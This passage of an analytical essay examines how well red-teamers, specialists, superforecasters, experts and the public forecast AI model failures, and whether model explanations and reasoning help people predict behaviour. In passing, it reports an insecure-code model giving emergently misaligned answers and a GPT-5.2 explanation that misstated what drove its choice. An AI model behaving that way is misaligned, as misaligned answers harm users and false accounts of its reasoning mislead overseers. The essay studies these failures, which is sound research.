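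A fairer test of safety experts would use a whole set of experiments, including those with unsurprising results. Chen and colleagues built such a test but compared only automated forecasters. They showed leading language models 100 of the training examples, described the model and the type of failure, and asked how likely that failure was. The AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. On a version of the test in which half the cases were failures, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did no better than chance, with accuracies of 48.8% and 51.0%.

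A statistical model did better, with an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. It combined an AI's reading of the dataset with the past frequency of each failure and the target model's behaviour before training. Always forecasting 22% would have given a Brier score of about 0.172, so the statistical model's score was roughly 22% lower, where lower is better. Safety experts could answer the same questions to test whether they beat an AUC of 0.80. The test set has 426 questions, but many share a training dataset, and the dataset affects the outcome more than the target model or the type of failure does. The comparison would therefore need to treat questions about the same dataset as related.

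### Red-teamers

No published study appears to have asked red-teamers and lay people to forecast the same model failures. There also seem to be no public records of red-teamers estimating an attack's chance of success before trying it, which would at least show how well calibrated they are. Any claim that they are good or bad forecasters is therefore a guess based on what their work is like.

The main reason to expect red-teamers to have an advantage in forecasting failures is that they know which inputs break models. They also find out within seconds whether an attack worked, which ought to help them learn. Some of what they could learn is far from obvious. Evans reports that the insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when questions were formatted like the coding requests in its training data. A red-teamer who had experimented with different formats might have predicted this, while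 someone who had only chatted with the model would have had no reason to. But this shows only that there is something to learn. A red-teamer could know that one format is riskier than another without knowing whether the model fails 5% or 50% of the time with that format.

Red-teamers may forecast failures poorly because they mostly see failures they have worked to produce. Suppose a red-teamer tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 5% chance of making the model fail. About 50 will succeed. If she saves those 50 as "prompts that break the model" and runs them again, only about two or three will work. The other successes were luck, but she couldn't have known that from the saved prompts alone.

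This kind of selection also explains why emergent misalignment looked more than three times as common on the eight hand-picked questions as on the pre-registered ones. It may help explain why OpenAI's difficult prompts were a poor guide to ordinary use.

Red-teamers can also predict correctly that they will make a model fail but overestimate how often it will fail for ordinary users, because red-teamers can keep trying. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure that occurs 1% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 attempts. A red-teamer can therefore be right to expect to produce a failure that ordinary users will rarely see.

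Experience with old attacks may make some new failures harder to foresee. Asking for a napalm recipe is a standard safety check, and the model trained on insecure code passed it. Researchers discovered the problem by asking an innocent question. A red-teamer who had tried only requests like the napalm one would have seen mostly refusals and might have forecast a low failure rate.

None of this shows that red-teamers overstate failure rates, since they know their prompts are unusual and may allow for that. One study could test both arguments. Red-teamers and lay people would see the same 200 prompts, half from attacks and half from ordinary conversations, and estimate the probability that the model fails on each. They would also estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. If knowing what breaks models is an advantage, red-teamers should have the higher AUC on the attack prompts. If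 they generalise from the failures they have seen, their estimate for ordinary use should be too high. Both could be true, in which case recalibration would correct the overestimate without removing their advantage on attack prompts.

### Subject specialists

The evidence is better for people who know the subject of a question, though nobody collected it to measure forecasts of AI failures. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to predict the results of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, so the answers wouldn't be in the models' training data, and the models couldn't search the web. A model failed if it picked a wrong option, gave a number outside an accepted range, or wrote an answer that didn't meet criteria set by a specialist.

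Scientists, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, also answered questions in their own areas of research. They were right about 20% of the time, while the models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since had successors, so the model figures may be out of date.

The scientists and the models rated every question from 1 to 5 on their confidence in their answer, the question's difficulty, and its feasibility, meaning whether someone could work out the result without running the experiment. The scientists were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Since they were right only 20% of the time overall, at most about a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating, so the scientists were identifying a small group of results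 that they could usually predict.

The models' ratings of their own confidence and of each question's feasibility barely predicted whether their answers were correct. Accuracy stayed at around 20% whether these ratings were high or low. Background facts chosen by specialists raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average but hardly changed the confidence ratings.

The models were right more often on questions the scientists had rated feasible than on those they had rated difficult. The scientists' ratings would have been a better guide to which predictions needed checking than the models' stated confidence.

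Sehwag and colleagues asked scientists how predictable the experiment was, not whether a model would get it wrong, so the ratings don't quite show that specialists can forecast model failures. A rating of 4 isn't a probability, and the scientists' own success rate of 80% on the most feasible questions may not apply to any model. To test the ratings as forecasts, someone would have to convert them into failure rates on one set of questions and check those rates on another.

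The study also had no lay raters. The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on those that asked for a number, so someone who knew no chemistry could have predicted more failures on the numerical questions from the format alone. A fair test of specialist knowledge would compare questions of the same format and check whether the ratings still separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

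These results may seem to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments with school maths problems, in which lay people predicted AI performance poorly because they assumed that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI.

The two findings are compatible because questions can be hard for different reasons. A school maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, but adults fail because they have forgotten the method or make a slip, and an AI may not share those weaknesses. Adults' failure rate on such a problem mostly measures what they have forgotten. The result of an experiment may be unpredictable because nobody yet knows enough about the enzyme or alloy involved, which limits a language model as much as a chemist. Feasibility ratings measure this kind of difficulty directly.

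The studies also differ in their models, subjects and raters, so this explanation needs testing. Researchers could ask mathematicians to rate the difficulty of the school problems and lay people to rate that of the experiments. If the mathematicians' ratings also failed to predict ChatGPT's errors, and lay people's ratings of the experiments were nearly as predictive as the scientists', the type of question would matter more than the rater's expertise. If only the specialists' ratings were predictive, in both subjects, that would be evidence that expertise explains the difference.

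A pharmacist who wants to predict a chatbot's errors should consider why a question is hard. If the research on a drug interaction is thin or contradictory, the chatbot will probably struggle too. If students often get a dosage calculation wrong because it has many steps, that is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will get it wrong.

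## Experts, superforecasters and the public on the same questions

A few large studies have put the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public. Most of the questions are about what AI will be able to do rather than how it will misbehave, but a forecast of a test score is also a forecast of a failure rate. For example, someone who expects the best model to solve 14% of a set of programming problems expects it to fail on the other 86%.

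Skill at forecasting benchmark scores is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting misbehaviour. Developers compete to raise benchmark scores, so the scores mostly go up, and a forecaster can do fairly well by extending the trend. Misbehaviour has no such steady trend, and several of the rates that OpenAI tracks rose with one release, fell with the next and then rose again. Benchmarks also measure what a model can do when asked, whereas misbehaviour, such as inventing a search result, is something nobody asked for. A forecaster who overestimates failure on a test can even underestimate danger, because someone who wrongly expects a model to fail a virology test will see less risk in releasing it.

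### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions, agreed on a forecast and set out the best arguments for and against it. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had moved the other's views much.

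Many of the 172 questions concern the distant future. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size separates the 50th and 57th percentiles. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

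Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. They were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, who answered a subset of the questions in a separate survey.

That gap probably reflects more than ability. Tournament participants had months to think, wrote down their reasons and argued with one another, while the survey didn't ask the graduates for reasons. Some of the graduates' answers look hasty. Their median forecast put human extinction in the year 2500, but they expected only 9 billion more births, which would take about 70 years at the current rate of roughly 130 million a year. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. In the pandemic study of social scientists, where lay people worked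 from the same data as the experts, the overall difference in accuracy was not significant.

Experts and superforecasters did differ on AI. The institute looked at three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also looked at whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

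| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to fail more than it did, and superforecasters expected more failure than experts. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four results makes those results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But this treats the results as independent, and all four depended on whether language models would improve faster than people expected in 2022. Together they therefore provide little more evidence than one result would.

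The Olympiad question also favours whoever expected rapid progress, because it could resolve this early only if AI won gold. Experts still lead without that question, with an average of 30.0% compared with 12.2% for superforecasters.

The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so superforecasters must have done better than experts on some subjects other than AI. Climate technology was one of them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology, where progress was slow, but less accurate on AI, where it was fast. Their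 low forecasts for AI may therefore come from a general habit of expecting little change, which helps their accuracy on most subjects.

The same habit would explain why individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had likewise failed to beat a rule that predicted more of the same. The institute attributes the forecasters' failure partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores change quickly, and a no-change forecast for MATH made in 2022 would have been badly wrong. The overall result is therefore a poor guide to whether people can beat a simple rule on AI.

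### What pooling adds

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. That gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups of participants, so a developer choosing between a careful search for the right kind of forecaster and a survey of a dozen competent ones should probably choose the survey. However, there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat trend extrapolation.

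The groups still differ in accuracy when their forecasts are pooled. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives Brier scores for human forecasts on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events in general.

| | Mean forecast | Median forecast | Average number of answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1123 | 0.1110 | 8 |
| Public | 0.1586 | 0.1450 | 49 |

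The public sample had six times as many people, but this did not make up for its lower accuracy. Using the mean or the median makes little difference for superforecasters but a considerable difference for the public, presumably because a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot while barely moving the median. Organisers who survey lay people about model failures should therefore use the median and announce this before they see the results.

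Pooling didn't save the superforecasters from their shared error about the Olympiad, since their 2.3% was already a group forecast.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public monthly for three years. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Few of them are likely to specialise in AI safety, so the panel mostly tests whether broad knowledge of AI helps people forecast.

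In late 2025, participants in a LEAP survey forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

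However, a reader pointed out under the institute's post that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. When LEAP asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no model had solved before. The standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points. The experts' forecasts were still too low, because the question was about the best score reached, which is now at least 33%, but the size of their error reflects the small number of problems as much as their judgement.

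LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 allows a comparison of all three groups. It used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called the 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. A forecast of the horizon is thus a forecast of where the failure rate reaches 20%. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

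| | Record at the end of 2026 | Year in which the record reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two. Panelists who answered in the last days may have known the new value, which would make their forecasts look better than they were.

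The experts' two median forecasts are hard to reconcile. They imply a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4, more than a doubling, in about eight months, but then about four years to reach 8 hours, only a little more than one further doubling. Because these are medians, perhaps no single expert held both views, but anyone who used both for planning would be assuming a sharp slowdown from 2027. The public's medians imply an even sharper one. Organisers can check forecasts for such inconsistencies before any outcome is known.

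Superforecasters no longer expect consistently less of AI than experts do. In the late 2025 survey, experts still tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed, but by spring 2026 superforecasters expected AI to reach the 8-hour mark two years sooner than experts did. LEAP also asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Superforecasters started lower and seem to have changed their minds more in response to the evidence. It is too early to tell whether they changed them by the right amount.

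In one LEAP question, panelists forecast whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Their answers are forecasts of the panel's opinion, but can easily be misreported as the probability that artificial general intelligence will exist by then. The institute had to revise its first report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type.

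### Volunteers with an interest in AI safety

The group closest to the AI safety community made better benchmark forecasts, although the survey had no comparison group. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 volunteers, recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, most of them five years or less. Three-quarters thought human-level AI had a more than 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI calls such views fairly common within the AI safety community.

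Four of the five benchmarks report a percentage of tasks solved, so the volunteers' median forecasts convert directly into failure rates.

| Benchmark | Expected failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 60% | 59.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 12% | 19.1% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 40% | 27.4% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 38% | 18% |

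Epoch AI counts only Cybench as a clear miss, which is fair if the aim is to forecast scores. If the aim is to forecast failures, the error on SWE-bench Verified matters too. The volunteers forecast a best score of 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the best model failed about 1.6 times as often as they expected. When scores are near 100%, even a small error in the forecast score can mean a large error in the forecast failure rate.

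Volunteers who answered late had much less left to predict, an advantage that LEAP's panelists mostly lacked. The volunteers' survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The volunteers' forecasts also covered only one year, compared with nearly three for the tournament's AI questions.

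The volunteers did less well at forecasting OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the volunteers' accuracy. Still, Epoch AI plausibly attributes their weaker results outside benchmarks to a shortage of good data to extrapolate from, and forecasters of misbehaviour usually have even less.

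### Two forecasts about biology

Forecasters can also be wrong about whether AI already has a capability. For the 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants in both groups expected this after 2030. According to the study, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

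The mistake about timing also affected which risk estimate applied. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. A reader who took the lower figure from the survey in mid-2025 would have been assuming that AI could not yet match the virologists, which was no longer true. Nobody knows whether either figure is accurate, but the higher one followed from the experts' own reasoning.

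In a second study, forecasters made the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use language models from the summer of 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. The forecasts were about people working with models rather than models alone, but they are among the few AI forecasts by several kinds of expert that can be checked against a known outcome.

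| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast fell between those of the other two groups. All three medians were too high for the novices with language models, and chance doesn't easily explain this. About four of those novices succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%, below the superforecasters' median forecast of 16%.

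The specialists with the most relevant laboratory experience made the least accurate forecasts, but the medians suggest that they misjudged novices' ability more than the models' usefulness. They expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed without AI, when about one in fifteen did. They expected language models to increase the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. An expert who understands a model well could make the same mistake when forecasting how often users will fail with its help.

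With so few forecasters, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, so that order is likely but far from certain. The superforecasters' lead here may have the same explanation as their lead on climate technology and their larger errors on the 2022 benchmarks. In each case they expected less progress or success than the experts did, which would make them more accurate when outcomes were low and less accurate when outcomes were high.

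Forecasters seem to converge more after seeing results than after debating. In the 2022 tournament, the groups disagreed about as much after four months of debate as they had before. When Parry and colleagues showed their participants the outcome of the trial and one another's forecasts, estimates of the risk of a large outbreak varied much less afterwards. The participants could have learned from the trial or moved towards the crowd, and only learning from the trial would be a reason to trust the new estimates more.

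### An AI-caused disaster by 2050

LEAP respondents also estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

These numbers show that the groups disagree, but not which is more accurate, and a single outcome won't show which group reasoned best. If the event happens, superforecasters will have the best Brier score (0.09, against 0.14 for experts and 0.42 for the public). If it doesn't, the public will (0.12, against 0.38 for experts and 0.49 for superforecasters).

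The question could be resolved early, but that wouldn't show whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate. Both groups think that, if the disaster happens at all, there is a one in four chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying this by their overall probabilities gives about a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so if none happened by then, it would be only weak evidence against either forecast.

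Past accuracy cannot settle the question yet either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, identify the lack of resolved forecasts as a general weakness in forecasting the arrival of advanced AI. The shortage is at least as serious for forecasts of AI-caused harm.

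Even a confirmed disaster might not be a model failure. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A model that shuts down a power grid by mistake has failed, but one that helps an attacker do so may have done what its user asked, and whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the developer had forbidden it. The 62% and 70% figures cover both cases, so they can't be used as forecasts of how likely AI models are to fail on that scale.

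## What forecasters gain from seeing explanations and reasoning

A forecaster who can see why a model gave an answer might predict its next mistake better than one who sees only the answer. Researchers test this by asking people to predict a model's output on new inputs, with and without an explanation of how the model works. They call a model simulatable if people can predict its output well, and they judge an explanation by how much it improves their accuracy. The explanation can be a formula, a list of influential words, a heatmap over a picture, or the model's own written account.

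People can predict a model's output without realising that it is wrong. For example, someone who can't tell huskies from wolves might expect the model to answer "wolf" when shown a photo of a husky, but only someone who recognises the husky would be forecasting a failure.

### The simulatability test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two forms of the test. They used one model that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The form called forward simulation has four steps:

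1. Participants study 16 inputs together with the right answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs on the same new inputs again, without seeing explanations of those inputs.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input. They do this once without an explanation of the original output and once with it. The gain is their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

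A test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output doesn't work if the explanation reveals that output. One of the methods, LIME, lists the features that most influenced an output, with their weights, and also shows the probability that the model assigned to each answer. Anyone who saw this for the case they had to predict could read off the output without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed participants explanations of the cases they had to predict. A language model's reasoning poses the same problem because it usually ends in the answer, so a fair test has to cut the reasoning off before the answer or ask forecasters to predict the model's answer to a different question.

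Hase and Bansal also balanced the forward test so that the model was right on half the cases, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the right answer. Everyone had to predict every case, because letting people skip cases would make an explanation that applied to only a few cases look better than it was.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Without explanations, they correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8) on incomes but by 1.0 on reviews. A method that shows the known example most similar to the input raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests but not in the forward tests.

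These were the only two statistically significant gains among 20 overlapping comparisons, and neither would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these two methods help, and it was too small to rule out moderate gains from the other three.

Individual cases suggest when an explanation is useful. The model had classed the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" as the main reasons. The altered version kept both words, and the model still classed it as positive. Participants got three of six answers right before seeing LIME or the similar example, and five of six after. In another review, LIME gave very little weight to three words, but changing them turned the model's verdict negative. Only 7 of 13 answers to that case were right with explanations.

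Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings correlated with better predictions. Forecasters' ratings are therefore a poor basis for choosing which explanations to show them.

### Seeing where a model looks

Everyone in that experiment predicted the same cases twice, first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of any gain. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by assigning each person to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of heatmap, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model's label. In each of three rounds, participants studied five labelled pictures, then predicted the model's labels for seven new ones without heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps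 unrelated to the model, in case any coloured overlay made people pay more attention.

| Accuracy in the third round | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

Picking the best of six methods makes the heatmaps look more helpful than they are, but three of the methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves. None helped with the foxes.

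The husky model relied on the background, such as snow. A heatmap makes that obvious, so a person who notices it can predict that the model will mislabel a husky standing in snow. The fox model didn't rely on such a simple cue. Colin and colleagues chose the two species because the model often confused them, which makes this the closest of the three tasks to forecasting the failures of a generally good model. They suggest that heatmaps failed here because they show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. Knowing that the ears influenced the label doesn't help if both animals have similar ears and nobody knows which detail of the ear mattered.

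*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) summarises an earlier experiment that tested how far explanations help people predict the answers and failures of a model that answers questions about pictures. Highlighting parts of the picture did not help in that experiment either.

### How a visible formula can hide a mistake

For very simple models, people can see the whole formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. In the first two experiments, participants also guessed the model's price before seeing it. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but both versions gave the same rounded prices.

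People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used an apartment-pricing model that added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. They made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. Those without the formula apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted its output badly, but their own price estimates were more sensible.

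This probably happened because the formula drew participants' attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the effect returned, except among participants who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Forecasters can likewise work out their own answer and note anything odd about the case before they read how the model handled it.

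Pricing apartments with a short formula is very different from using a chatbot, but a chatbot's long explanation could have the same effect on a reader who follows each step and forgets to ask whether the question contained a false assumption.

### A language model's account of itself

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two standards for a language model's prose explanations of its answers. An explanation should let readers infer the model's answers to many other questions, and those inferences should be correct. These standards are harder to check when the output is a long text, because nobody can list every answer a reader would consider possible. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore breaks a reader's expectations into separate pieces of information and checks whether they appear in the output.

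The most relevant recent test with people found that explanations helped very little. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 students a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer a related question. When students also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

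Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question. When the related question added a relevant fact, students were right 76% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it. When it changed a background assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…"), they were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, worse than chance. The explanation covered the original situation and often didn't mention the condition that had changed.

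Some explanations made predictions worse. One student predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then changed to a wrong prediction after reading its explanation. The student reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger.

Even the two-point gain may be an overestimate. Hong and Roth say the explanation was about GPT-4's first answer, but they told students in the instructions that it was about the follow-up question. If the instructions were accurate, the explanation could have revealed some of the answers.

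Studies that replace human readers with other language models report larger gains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models tried to predict their answers for similar patients. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

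normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. By this measure, the explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The same calculation gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's students, although the questions were different.

A model's own explanations helped predictors more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that wrote them. But 5% to 15% of them were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men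 and women changed places, it swerved.

There are good reasons not to expect human readers to gain as much. In a separate part of Hong and Roth's study, GPT-3.5 took the students' role. On one set of questions, GPT-4's explanations raised its accuracy from 48% to 81%. GPT-3.5 could decline to guess, but this counted as an error. It guessed on 57% of the questions without an explanation and on 91% with one. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%, so most of the apparent gain came from guessing more often. Hase and Bansal had prevented this by requiring an answer to every case. On the questions that the students also answered, the predictions of the language model standing in for them matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

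Language models may also predict one another's errors without relying much on explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that smaller models gave to texts. The smaller models were wrong on half the cases, so a predictor that always gave the right label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored over 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the smaller models' behaviour, which means they correctly predicted at least 40% of the smaller models' mistakes. Adding explanations usually did little to improve the scores.

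When Poché and colleagues replaced the label names with codes such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was one that revealed the name behind each code. They recommend including a deliberate leak like this as a comparison and choosing more cases where the model fails. Both suggestions would also improve tests with people.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, so a forecaster might use it to work out what the answer depended on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify these dependencies.

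The researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on simple school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the original had depended on the deleted one. Participants saw a marked sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the only one whose deletion changed the marked sentence's meaning. As a hint, they also saw the start of the new sentence.

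One problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice among the four options is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model went on to consider what it should find first. Another option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the source of the marked sentence, but deleting it made no such difference, presumably because the figure was still in the problem.

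The 80 participants averaged 29.0% correct over 50 questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and taking more time over a question didn't help. Pooling answers helped somewhat, but the most popular choice was still correct on only 40% of the questions. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and only 20.9% on Qwen3's, so results for one model may not carry over to another.

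The study did not test forecasts of failure, since the models solved every problem and participants were not asked to predict the final answers. A reader who spots a wrong multiplication in the reasoning can reasonably expect a wrong answer without knowing which earlier sentence caused the error. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning can also change the model's next sentence without changing its answer.

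The result matters more for forecasts about what would happen under other conditions. Suppose a model's reasoning includes a remark that the patient is a child, and the model then calculates a safe dose correctly. A pharmacist might conclude that the remark prevented an error and that the model will fail whenever its reasoning lacks such a remark. That forecast depends on the kind of inference that participants got wrong. It would be safer to rerun the model with a different patient age or without the remark.

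### Trained and untrained readers

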